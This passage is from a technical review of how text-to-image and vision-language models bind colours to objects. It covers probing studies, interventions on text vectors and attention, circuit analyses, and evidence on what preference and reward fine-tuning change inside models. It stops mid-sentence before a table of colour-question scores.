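Suppose every scene has either a red cube and a blue ball or a blue cube and a red ball, with equal probability. Both scenes contain the same four features, so knowing F leaves one bit of uncertainty about the pairing. A code supplies that whole bit if it always distinguishes the two scenes, and none of it if it is a bag-of-words code.

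Researchers cannot compute H(O | Z) directly, so they estimate it from a probe's average prediction loss on test images. Apart from sampling error, this loss is never lower than H(O | Z), and it gets closer as the probe improves. A weak probe therefore makes the binding information look smaller than it is. The measure that excludes features is less reliable because it subtracts a second estimate, which has its own error.

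Huang, Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. The model divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole picture. They used crowded test pictures, each with 18 objects in six colours and six shapes.

| Vectors | Probe | Share of binding information read | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
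| Summary | linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary | quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary | deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | attention and quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of numbers in the vector, outperformed the linear probe, and nearly all of the gain was on binding. A much larger deep network did only slightly better. The patch vectors contained most of the information missing from the summary. The probe that read them first used attention to select relevant patches, roughly as a later network could.

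CLIP scored between 40% and 68% on the share beyond features, depending on the pictures, when the probes used its summary together with an average of its patches. Raising its input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the score from 47.7% to 56.4% on seven colours and seven shapes. These results are compatible with the near-perfect probe results of Koishigarina and colleagues, whose main test had only two objects per scene. A single vector can evidently hold a few pairings well but loses many of them when a scene contains many objects.

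### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that the pairing is present and readable, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, as Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge. The probe may also have partly learned the pairing itself, rather than just reading it from the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label, so that "cube" might always count as a 7 and "ball" as a 2, and trained the probe to predict these labels as well as the real ones. The probe can get the random labels right only by memorising them. Its "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

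Their example was identifying parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, although the two probes did almost equally well on the real task.

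*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's check, arguing that choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, and that a more complex probe is less likely to underestimate what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also challenges the check, reporting that accuracy on random labels dropped sharply when the vectors came from an untrained network, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

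Which probe is better depends on the question. A strong probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, but that question is almost trivial for a text encoder. The prompt specifies which object is red, and an encoder would have to discard a lot before a powerful enough probe could no longer recover it. Even from untrained encoders, Uselis and colleagues' linear probes identified all the objects in 60% of captions and 71% of pictures. Image generation depends on whether the denoiser can extract the pairing, and nobody knows exactly which kind of probe the denoiser resembles.

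Testing on withheld combinations also guards against memorisation, since a probe that has memorised its training scenes will fail on new ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses separate training and test words and a minimal linear probe where control tasks are unsuitable. For binding, the strictest test would withhold individual pairs, such as red cubes, which requires a probe that treats colour and shape separately.

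None of these safeguards shows that a generator uses the information, which takes an intervention.

### What image generators read

Stable Diffusion's denoiser reads CLIP's separate token vectors, not its summary vector. *TIE* (2026) explains that each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. In "a red cube and a blue ball", the vector for "cube" can include information from "red" but not from "blue", while the vector for "ball" can include information from the whole phrase. In "a cube that is red", the vector for "cube" cannot include the colour.

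The probes of CLIP's summary vector therefore do not show how much binding information Stable Diffusion receives. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) suggests that the token vectors probably represent binding poorly, because CLIP's training shapes them only indirectly. But *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, most of the prompt's meaning was concentrated in a single token. If that token contains the pairing of colours with objects, the denoiser could use it, but would still have to match each colour to the right region of the image.

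Kaplan and colleagues intervened on the prompt encoding instead of probing it. They encoded a whole prompt, replaced all the vectors except those of one word or phrase with blank padding, and generated an image from the result. In FLUX.1-schnell, which mainly uses a T5 encoder, the vector for "dog" from the prompt "a green dog" produced a dog with no sign of green. Across 15,950 pairs of words or phrases from the same prompts, the image of one item showed the other's influence in only 11% of cases. That influence was sometimes harmful, as when the pool in "a pool by a table" became a pool table.

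In this generator, the encoder mostly does not attach the colour to the object's vector. The vector for "dog" might still contain a more abstract clue, such as which earlier word describes it, but this clue would have no visible effect when that word is missing.

In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed such clues as well. They replaced each word's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences in which the word occupied the same position. The averaged vector contains the word's meaning and position, but no information about its neighbours in the prompt. The table gives GenEval scores in per cent, along with the rough estimate used earlier for a model that never confuses the two colours.

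| Generator | Text vectors | Two objects | One coloured object | Binding | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | original | 82.6 | 81.2 | 52.0 | 54 |
| SD3 | without context | 77.5 | 80.4 | 49.8 | 50 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | original | 90.4 | 78.3 | 54.8 | 55 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | without context | 88.8 | 79.2 | 55.1 | 56 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | original | 92.7 | 88.7 | 66.8 | 73 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | without context | 58.9 | 83.6 | 49.5 | 41 |

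SD3 and FLUX.1-schnell bound colours to objects about as well from text vectors without context as from vectors with it. The vectors without context contained only the words and their order, so the denoisers must have derived the pairing from those. Without the position labels, the denoisers could not have distinguished the two pairings, because cross-attention sums information from all tokens regardless of order.

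This is the most direct evidence that modern generators have a way to bind attributes before any preference or reward fine-tuning. It makes elicitation more plausible for SD3.5-Medium, which is in the same family as SD3 and uses the same kinds of text encoder. That method may be narrow, though, because joining neighbouring words is enough for GenEval's template. On DPG-Bench's long descriptions, a VLM judged the pictures SD3 generated without context to be at least as good as the originals for only 47% of prompts, which suggests that context matters more there.

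The result does not extend to older generators. When Spingarn and colleagues gave SD2.1 and SDXL vectors without context, the pictures were unrelated to the prompts. These models may depend on the encoder to interpret the sentence, or the altered vectors may have been too different from those used in training. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer of similar size on the same T5 vectors. Without context, the transformer's pictures were at least as good as those it made from the original vectors 68% of the time, compared with 26% for the U-Net.

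The binding score of FLUX.2 Klein, which uses the language model Qwen3 as its encoder, fell from 66.8 to 49.5 without context. Its score for drawing two objects fell by even more, so missing objects could account for the whole drop in binding. The drop therefore doesn't show that the denoiser relied on Qwen3 to pair colours with objects.

A language model's vectors may represent the pairing more clearly than CLIP's, but the denoiser still has to use them. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that generators that used only the last layer of a language model did worse than one that used T5. A better encoder can therefore represent the pairing in a layer that is not passed to the denoiser.

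## Where in the model binding can be changed

Interventions can show whether a model uses the pairing that a probe finds, which the probe alone cannot show. For example, researchers might replace the part of the text vectors that links red to the cube. If the cube then turns blue, the denoiser was relying on that part.

Interventions can also correct errors, which helps separate elicitation from repair. If better text vectors make an untuned denoiser put the colours on the right objects, then the denoiser could already draw the correct picture, and the fault was in its input. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have edited the right place in the wrong way.

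### A warning sign in the text encoder

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, compared where in the model a failure is visible with where an edit helps. In each of their 216 pairs of prompts, the object and setting are the same, but one prompt has a common attribute and the other a rare one, for example a studio photo of a red pizza and one of a blue pizza.

For each prompt, they encoded the attribute, the object and the setting separately. Simple formulas, fitted to the common prompts, then predicted the vector h of the full prompt from those of its parts. The relative error is

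R = ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

where ĥ is the prediction. Wu and Summa combine such errors into a Compositional Stress Index. A high value means that the encoder's vector for "a blue pizza" is not what its parts would lead you to expect.

The index separated rare prompts from common ones almost perfectly for the text encoders of SD1.5 and SDXL and for SD3's T5. Part of this separation was easy to achieve, since ranking by word frequency alone puts a rare prompt above a common one 79% of the time, and formulas fitted to common prompts tend to fit rare ones badly. More usefully, among the rare prompts, the full index, which adds some measurements of the denoiser's attention, correlated at 0.68 with how often the VLM BLIP failed to find the requested attribute in the pictures.

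If the flagged error caused these failures, reducing it should improve the pictures. Wu and Summa trained adapters, small networks that adjust the text vectors, to make the vectors of rare prompts more like those of common ones. They also tried editing cross-attention inside the denoiser. They scored the results by the share of pixels in the object's region that had the requested colour.

| Intervention | Prompts | Change in share of correctly coloured pixels |
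|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the whole-prompt vector | 7 | 0 |
| Adapter on the token vectors | 7 | 0 |
| Adapter on the token vectors, second test | 6 | −0.068 |
| Cross-attention edit, same six prompts | 6 | +0.027 |
| More attention to the colour word in one block of SDXL | 52 | +0.006 |
| More attention to the colour word in one block of SD1.5 | 52 | +0.008 |

The adapters reduced the error that the index measures, but the colours stayed the same or got worse. In further runs on 52 prompts, no adapter of any size tested produced a significant gain, and those that adjusted token vectors lowered colour accuracy.

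There is much less evidence that editing attention works. The test on six prompts gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest it can give with that few. The results for all six must therefore have changed in the same direction, but six prompts are too few to predict much about others.

Wu and Summa next edited one block of the U-Net at a time. They first looked for the block where attention differed most between common and rare prompts, and found it deep in the half of the network that shrinks the image. Strengthening attention to the colour word in that block had no detectable effect. The largest average gains, 0.006 and 0.008 in the table, came from the first active block of the half that builds the image up again. Each gain is significant when tested alone. However, testing five blocks in SDXL and seven in SD1.5 makes a chance gain more likely, and neither result remains significant after correcting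 for this.

Removing information had larger effects. When Wu and Summa flattened all cross-attention in that same SDXL block, so that each image region weighted every token equally, the share of correctly coloured pixels fell by 0.134. In SD1.5, flattening the first two blocks of the shrinking half caused the largest falls (0.220 and 0.173). The two models evidently need different blocks to colour an object. A block can also be necessary for this without being a good place to add attention.

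In a further check on 220 prompts for SDXL, the edit shifted colours towards the requested one as much in the background as on the object, which makes the small gains less relevant to binding. An edit that tints the whole picture blue would raise the score for a blue pizza, but it would make the cube the wrong colour when the prompt asks for a red cube beside a blue ball.

The prompts also contain only one object, so a pizza in the wrong colour is a feature error, not a swap of attributes between objects. Wu and Summa's best-supported finding is therefore that correcting an internal measurement may not improve the pictures, even if that measurement can predict which prompts will fail.

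### A projection that does help

An earlier experiment improved attribute binding by changing only the text vectors. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) first tested how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 could do with ideal vectors. For each T2I-CompBench prompt, they collected pictures that matched it well, froze the denoiser, and adjusted the text vectors until the denoiser predicted the noise in those pictures as accurately as possible. Compared with CLIP's own vectors, the adjusted vectors raised the generated pictures' scores from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture, and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape.

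The denoiser could therefore draw many scenes that it usually got wrong. The experiment doesn't show that the denoiser could tell from words which attribute belongs to which object, because vectors fitted to pictures of a red book and a yellow vase can specify much more than the prompt does, including where the objects are.

A practical method has to work without fitting new vectors to every prompt. Zarei and colleagues trained one linear projection for all prompts, which they call WiCLP. It computes each token's new vector from the old vectors of that token and its neighbours:

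cᵢ′ = Wᵀ [cᵢ₋ₛ, …, cᵢ, …, cᵢ₊ₛ] + b

Here s is the number of neighbours on each side, and training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b. In "a red cube", the projection can mix more of the vector for "red" into the vector for "cube". The projection raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score from 0.377 to 0.484 without neighbours and to 0.538 with them, slightly higher than the 0.517 from retraining the whole of CLIP.

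| Model | Text encoder | Colour score before | With WiCLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.377 | 0.538 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP | 0.507 | 0.650 |
| SDXL | two CLIPs | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 0.388 | 0.529 |
| SD3 | two CLIPs and T5 | 0.816 | 0.821 |

The training pictures for the last three models came from newer generators, including SDXL and SD3. SDXL reached only 0.693 with the original training pictures.

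WiCLP's gain on SDXL is about as large as BiDPO's on the same benchmark. The denoiser stayed frozen under WiCLP, so a gain of this size is possible without training it. But BiDPO barely changed SDXL's score on GenEval's binding prompts, and WiCLP's gain may depend on the benchmark just as much. PixArt-α also improved, which suggests that the problem is not specific to CLIP. SD3 hardly improved, perhaps because it already used its text vectors well.

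The scores probably overstate the method's benefit, because Zarei and colleagues generated 210 pictures per prompt and trained on the 30 that scored highest on the same VLM-based metric they used for evaluation. People saw a smaller difference. They preferred Stable Diffusion 1.4 with WiCLP in 51.9% of comparisons and the original in 34.6%, and rated the rest equal. The scores also do not distinguish swapped colours from missing objects.

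Zarei and colleagues, like Wu and Summa later, found a visible fault but gained little by correcting it. In CLIP's last layer, "car" in "a green bench and a red car" attends more to "green" than to "red". The same happens in about two thirds of the benchmark's colour prompts of this form. Suppressing the unwanted attention by hand and strengthening the right connections improved scores by only 2.93%.

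### Why the training objective may matter

Wu and Summa's adapters and WiCLP both adjust text vectors, but training judges the adjustments differently. The adapters' loss compares vectors with other vectors. It never involves the denoiser. WiCLP's loss is the denoiser's own prediction error,

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c′, t)‖²

where ε is the noise added to a training picture, xₜ is the noisy picture and c′ stands for the projected text vectors. Training sends the error signal back through the frozen denoiser, so the vectors move in whatever direction improves its predictions.

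The first objective can favor the wrong change. Suppose the vector for a rare prompt is (5, 1), the target is (0, 2), and the denoiser uses only the second number. Changing the vector to (0, 1) cuts the squared error from 26 to 1 but has no effect on the picture. The denoiser would get the correct second number if the vector were changed to (5, 2), but that only reduces the error to 25.

Wu and Summa limit their conclusion to adapters trained to reduce the flagged error. The training objective is a likely reason for the different results, but the experiments also differ in their prompts, scores and the capacity of the added networks. Training the same adapter with each loss on the same two-object prompts would show how much the objective matters.

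### Steering attention during generation

Attention guidance changes no weights. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, introduced an influential version called SynGen. A grammar parser first identifies which adjective belongs to which noun. Each word has an attention map, which shows where in the picture the image regions attend to it. For a correct picture, the maps for "red" and "cube" should overlap, and neither should overlap much with the maps for "blue" and "ball". SynGen expresses this as a loss:

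L = (distance between each adjective's map and its noun's map) − (average distance from those maps to the maps of unrelated words)

In each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the program nudges the half-finished image in the direction that lowers L, then lets the denoiser continue. The main drawback is that each picture takes about 10 seconds instead of about 4. Guiding every step also blurred some images.

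People judged each attribute in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without SynGen. In the table, an attribute can count as both correct and misplaced if it appears on its own object and also on another.

| Prompts | Attributes on the right object | Misplaced attributes | Missing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 59% → 95% | 69% → 24% | 21% → 3% |
| Unusual combinations | 48% → 75% | 30% → 19% | 26% → 16% |
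| Natural captions | 53% → 64% | 27% → 14% | 37% → 34% |

The natural captions provide the clearest evidence about binding, because SynGen halved the number of misplaced attributes on them while hardly changing the number of missing objects. On the simple templates, where the improvement looks largest, some of it came from drawing objects that had been missing.

*CCG Diffusion* extends this approach with a parser that uses a richer grammar, and compares methods on two very different generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 combines CLIP with a U-Net, while Sana combines the language model Gemma 2 with a diffusion transformer. These are the colour scores on T2I-CompBench++:

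| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Sana |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.379 | 0.680 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.576 | 0.690 |
| SynGen | 0.715 | 0.802 |
| CCG Diffusion | 0.742 | 0.807 |

Attend-and-Excite only strengthens attention to neglected nouns and uses no information about which colour belongs to which object. On Stable Diffusion, it still achieves more than half the gain of the best method, so missing objects were probably a large part of the problem there. On Sana, it added only one point, while SynGen, which aligns adjectives with nouns, added 12. Sana was presumably already drawing the objects but misplacing or ignoring their colours.

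Besides guiding attention, CCG Diffusion rewrites the prompt to give each object its own side of the picture. For "a blue banana and a green vase", it adds a preface that puts the banana on the left and the vase on the right. Removing this preface lowered the colour score by 0.065 on Sana but by only 0.021 on Stable Diffusion. Removing the loss that keeps each object's attention on its side lowered the score by 0.030 on Stable Diffusion and had no significant effect on Sana. *CCG Diffusion* suggests that Gemma conveys written instructions well enough for the denoiser to follow, and that CLIP often does not. Attention edits can still help on Sana, as SynGen's result shows, but here they added little once the prompt had separated the objects.

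In this kind of guidance, the parser determines which colour goes with which object. The improvement therefore shows that the untuned weights can draw many of the correct pictures when they are given the colour placement, but not that the denoiser can work out the pairing itself.

### Equal accuracy from different circuits

Two models can produce equally good pictures through different internal mechanisms. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two shapes in two colours and eight spatial arrangements, from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some models received vectors from T5, which reflect the whole sentence. Others received a fixed random vector for each token plus a label for its position in the prompt, which together encode only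 the identity and order of the words.

To find out how each model placed the objects, Wang and colleagues examined its attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer. In the largest model trained on random vectors, two heads did most of the work:

1. A head in layer 2 reads the relation words. Before any object is visible, it marks the part of the canvas where the first object belongs.
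2. A head in layer 4 reads the shape word for the marked region, and the object takes form there.

Blocking the first head's access to the relation words cut arrangement accuracy from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's access to the object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads made little difference. When the researchers gave the first head's mark directly to the second head, the second head attended from the marked region to the correct shape word, so the two heads seem to work in sequence.

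The model trained on T5 vectors hardly used the relation words. Hiding them or the colour words had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered shape, pairing and arrangement accuracy by 50%, because T5 had already mixed information from the rest of the sentence into that word's vector. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by editing the vector. When they subtracted the component for "lower left" and added a strengthened one for "lower right", the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

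In this artificial world, a denoiser can apparently get an object's colour from the shape word's vector. Kaplan and colleagues found no such effect in FLUX.1-schnell, where the T5 vector for "dog" in "a green dog" produced a dog with no green. Both generators use a T5 encoder, so the information a denoiser uses from text vectors must depend partly on its own training.

The two circuits gave similar scores until the researchers made a trivial change to the prompt, such as adding "the" before the second object.

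| Text vectors | Prompt | Colours on the right shapes | Correct arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with word order | as in training | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| Random, with word order | "the" added | 0.877 | 0.862 |
| T5 | as in training | 0.820 | 0.808 |
| T5 | "the" added | 0.894 | 0.498 |
| Random, without word order | as in training | 0.415 | 0.207 |

The extra word slightly changed T5's vector for the second shape, and the denoiser used the change as information about position. Reversing the sentence or using a synonym for a colour also greatly reduced the T5 model's arrangement accuracy. The random-vector model used the relation words directly and was much more stable. The added word did not harm colour pairing in either model, so this fragility in spatial relations may not extend to attributes.

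In the last row, the model had no information about word order. It still drew the right shapes 86% of the time, but it put the colours on the right shapes only about half as often, which is the rate expected from random pairing.

A benchmark score could likewise miss a difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, or between two tuned models that score the same. Slightly rewording the prompt is an easy way to look for such a difference. If two models both get "a red cube and a blue ball" right but only one fails when the prompt contains a harmless extra word, they probably bind differently.

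These models had only two colours and three shapes to learn, and a large generator may use several routes at once. Wang and colleagues found spatial information in both the relation words and the object words in PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator. But the model had non-trivial accuracy on only 8 of the 30 object pairs tested, so they had few successes to analyse.

### Strong attention can have little influence

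SynGen and CCG Diffusion use attention maps to identify which words shape which regions. In newer generators, attention to the prompt can be misleading. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, whose VLM text encoder wraps each prompt in chat formatting. On GenEval prompts, 76% of image-to-text attention went to five formatting tokens at the end, which contain almost no prompt-specific information when they leave the encoder.

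The researchers generated an apple and a banana, then copied attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt's words, replacing about 18% of the model's 1,440 heads was enough to produce a banana, whereas starting with the heads that attended most did not produce one. Further tests suggested that the prompt's meaning enters the image in the first layer, passes from there to the formatting tokens in the second, and remains available to later layers through those tokens.

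Li and colleagues then switched off 288 heads for the last 80% of the denoising steps. The GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 75.5 when they chose the heads that attended most to the prompt, but fell to 51.3 when they chose heads at random. The heads that attended most to the prompt were still active in the early steps, so they may still matter there.

The apple and banana experiments used a single denoising step of an accelerated version of the model, and they tested which object appeared, not whether it had the right colour. Colour information may take a different route through the model. Still, the results are a reason for caution about using tidier attention maps as evidence that a tuned model binds better.

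### How a vision-language model keeps track of objects

The most detailed causal account of a binding error comes from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that describes pictures. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave it grids of coloured shapes with captions that described all but one of them, and had it complete the caption. The model's vectors mainly reflected the undescribed object's location in the middle layers, then its colour and shape in later layers. This suggested that the model first works out a location, then uses it to look up the features there, much as location joins features in Treisman and Gelade's theory.

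To test this, the researchers asked the model for the colour of one shape in a grid of four and exchanged the position codes of two objects. They did this by computing the average difference between the attention keys of image patches at the two places, then adding it to one object's keys and subtracting it from the other's, without changing the picture. If the model looks up features by location, it should name the other object's colour. The edit had this effect 93% to 99% of the time in the layers that retrieve features, and far less often in earlier layers.

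The position codes were weaker when objects shared colours or shapes, and the model also made more mistakes in these scenes. Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak codes with average codes for the same locations, taken from scenes with more distinct objects.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, code replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
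| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Giving the model an average code for the correct location recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This was a substantial hint, but the model could use it to retrieve the right features without any retraining, so some of its errors came from losing the location. The other half of the loss may have another cause, or the average code may be an imperfect substitute.

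Assouel and colleagues tested one model on simple shapes and do not know why shared features weaken the position code. Their results are relevant to image generators mainly because similar models are used to score generated images. GenEval 2, for example, uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a later model from the same family that may share this weakness.

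## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

None of the interventions on image generators so far compared the same model before and after preference or reward fine-tuning. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures attribute binding and also reads or edits a generator's internal vectors both before and after such tuning. The available evidence comes from related cases: a tuned generator whose vectors nobody read, small language models, and VLMs.

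### The nearest study of an image generator

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, come closest. They compared SD3.5-Medium with its public Flow-GRPO version, and one of their experiments changed the weights directly. That version keeps the original weights and adds a LoRA adapter, a compact set of corrections. Where the base model uses a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

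W + λBA

where B and A are thin matrices and λ is 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and values in between give intermediate models without further training.

On prompts that specify a position, 16% of single pictures were correct at λ = 0. Raising λ in steps of a quarter increased this to 33%, 59%, 86% and 94%. At λ = 0.5, half the adapter's strength, 16 tries already included a correct picture for 96% of these prompts, up from 60%. The improvement therefore lies along a single line between two sets of weights. However, scaling every layer together doesn't show which layers matter or what their vectors contain.

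The most useful evidence on attribute binding comes from the generated pictures. Zhang and Liu generated 32 pictures per model for each of GenEval's 100 binding prompts, and counted a picture as correct only if it also had the exact number of each object. Tuning raised the share of correct pictures from 37% to 79%. The earlier rough estimate (two objects × colour²) gives 25% before tuning and 75% after, so better drawing and colouring could again account for the whole rise.

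They also grouped the prompts by how often the base model had succeeded on them. The table shows how often the tuned model succeeded on each group.

| Correct base pictures out of 32 | Position prompts, after tuning | All other GenEval prompts, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |

How often the base model had solved a position prompt made no difference to how well the tuned model did on it. On the other types of prompt, including binding, those that were harder for the base model were still harder for the tuned model. The base model never solved ten of the binding prompts, and only 24% of the tuned model's pictures for those ten were right. If fine-tuning had taught the model a general rule for pairing colours with objects, it should have done better on these prompts, unless the pictures were failing for another reason.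 At least one prompt did fail for another reason. For "a black kite and a green bear", the tuned model drew a green bear and a bird of prey, which is a different reading of "kite" rather than a binding error, and the judge never accepted the result.

Zhang and Liu call the binding gain mixed because the fine-tuned model succeeds more often on familiar prompts and also succeeds on some prompts the base model had never solved. All their scores come from the same detector that supplied the training reward.

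A generator's original training also affects how much it has left to learn from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tracked how their small diffusion transformers handled one test prompt during training. Models using T5's text vectors put colours on the right shapes as soon as they had learned the colours and shapes. Models using random word vectors learned the correct pairing gradually, and spatial relations later still.

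### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Jain and colleagues based their "wrapper" account on experiments with small models. In the main one, a transformer learned to count letters in a string, usually the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so counting the a's and adding one gave the right answer. When b had been rare in the original training, the model fine-tuned on this data did well only on strings with the same pattern. It had apparently kept its old method and added a small correction.

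Three tests of the model's internals supported this:

1. **Pruning.** After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a's and damaged the new skill.
2. **Probing.** A linear probe could usually still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's vectors.
3. **Reverse fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the model on its original task again. It recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps when the old ability had suited the new task, and in about 3,000 when it had only supported the shortcut. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and a higher learning rate.

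They repeated the last test on language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, then briefly trained them to use twists again. Some of the models had never really stopped, so the fairest comparison is between the two that had dropped to using twists in 12% of their stories and a control model that used them equally often but had never trained on them. After 30 steps of training to use twists, these two models used them in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control used them in 31%.

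These experiments are evidence against repair, but they don't distinguish elicitation from masking. A wrapper could elicit a sound method of pairing colours with objects by making the model use it more often, or mask a faulty one by hiding its errors on familiar prompts.

The wrapper account also has limits. In one of Jain and colleagues' setups, a higher learning rate changed the model's attention pattern when the training data contained no shortcut. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, the study of boxes and their contents, also found that fine-tuning both strengthened and enlarged an existing circuit. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) acknowledges several studies suggesting that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities, but adds that "conclusive evidence for this claim remains elusive". It also questions whether the earlier methods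 would work on the kinds of fine-tuning used on large models.

More recently, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used reinforcement learning to train the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four simulated environments. In one, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model's success rate rose from 13% to 80%. At 11 points from the start to the end of training, they trained probes on the model's vectors to answer simple questions about the pictures.

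| What the probe had to read | Vision encoder | Language layer 17 | Language layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holes in a frozen lake | 66–69%, no upward trend | 81% → 92% | 81% → 86% |
| Number of boxes in Sokoban | 21–24%, no upward trend | 48% → 64% | 46% → 61% |

The vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are the language layers' only source of information about it. Any information about the picture that probes decoded from later layers must therefore have already been in the encoder's output, although the probe there decoded it less accurately. Training seems to have made the later layers extract more of that information.

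The model's attention shifted in the same direction, with the average image token receiving slightly more attention relative to other tokens after tuning (0.358, up from 0.340). To test whether attention mattered, Zhang and colleagues added a constant, chosen by trying several values, to the attention that image tokens received in the later layers of the untuned model. This recovered part of fine-tuning's gain in question answering without changing any weights, which is good evidence that the untuned model already had some of the ability.

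The experiment tested a model that answers questions about pictures, specifically about counts, card values and the identity of objects, so it is only indirect evidence about attribute binding in a generator. If Flow-GRPO works similarly, probes should show little change in the text encoder's output, but the pairing of colours with objects should become easier to decode from the denoiser's activations.

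### Training that changes how a model binds

The clearest contrary case is a small language model from Buzeta and colleagues, which had to name the item paired with a coloured shape. After training on pictures, it identified the item by matching the colour word instead of relying on list position.

The researchers traced both methods by blocking attention between particular tokens and probing the intermediate vectors. Suppose the third shape in the list is a green circle, and the question is about green. At the word "green" in the question, the text-only model retrieved green's position in the list, third. At the later mention of "circle", it separately retrieved the circle's position, also third. It then chose the item whose position matched. A probe on the vector for "circle" could read its position easily but its colour poorly, so the model had never stored "green circle" as a unit.

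After training on pictures, the model copied the colour into the shape's vector, where a probe could now read it. Blocking the attention paths that moved this information showed that the model depended on them. This fits the definition of repair well, because the model answered using a colour-shape pairing that had been largely missing from that vector before the training.

Some tuned models learned to look up the item by its colour and others by its shape, depending on the image encoder and even on the random starting weights. A single tuned model may therefore be a poor guide to what a training method does in general.

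Larger models show a milder version of the change. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models with the VLMs built from them, measuring the ratio of each model's reliance on matching words to its reliance on their positions. From language model to VLM, the ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. All the language models already relied more on matching, so the training changed the mixture of two existing methods. The released language models and VLMs may also differ in ways other than training on pictures.

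The small model improved because list position was useless for the new pictures. Hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail, can also make a shortcut fail. BiDPO's captions with swapped colours are an example. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) trained three VLMs on 1,996 questions with two hard negatives each. The questions covered positions, colours, counts and relations such as a man wearing trousers.

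The control versions were trained on only some of the questions. The table shows the gains in percentage points on position questions from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark.

| Model | Trained on all questions | Trained on position questions only | Trained on the other questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +3.2 | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | +23.1 | +24.3 | +3.3 |
| Idefics2-8B | +6.0 | +4.9 | +2.3 |

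Each question had two answers, and Chodavarapu asked it with the answers in both orders because a model may tend to pick the first option. When a plain gray image replaced the picture, the models scored between 49% and 59%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The gains therefore depended on the pictures, and they came mostly from training on position questions.

Part of the gain carried over to new words. After training only on questions whose answer was left or right, LLaVA-NeXT gained 13.4 points on questions about above and below, about two thirds of the gain from training on all position questions. Less of the gain carried over when the form of the question changed. On true-or-false statements about positions, no model gained more than about three points.

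None of these results concern attributes. Chodavarapu's own benchmark includes 105 test questions about colour, such as "What color is the handle in the image?", with three possible answers. These are the scores before and after training on all question types:

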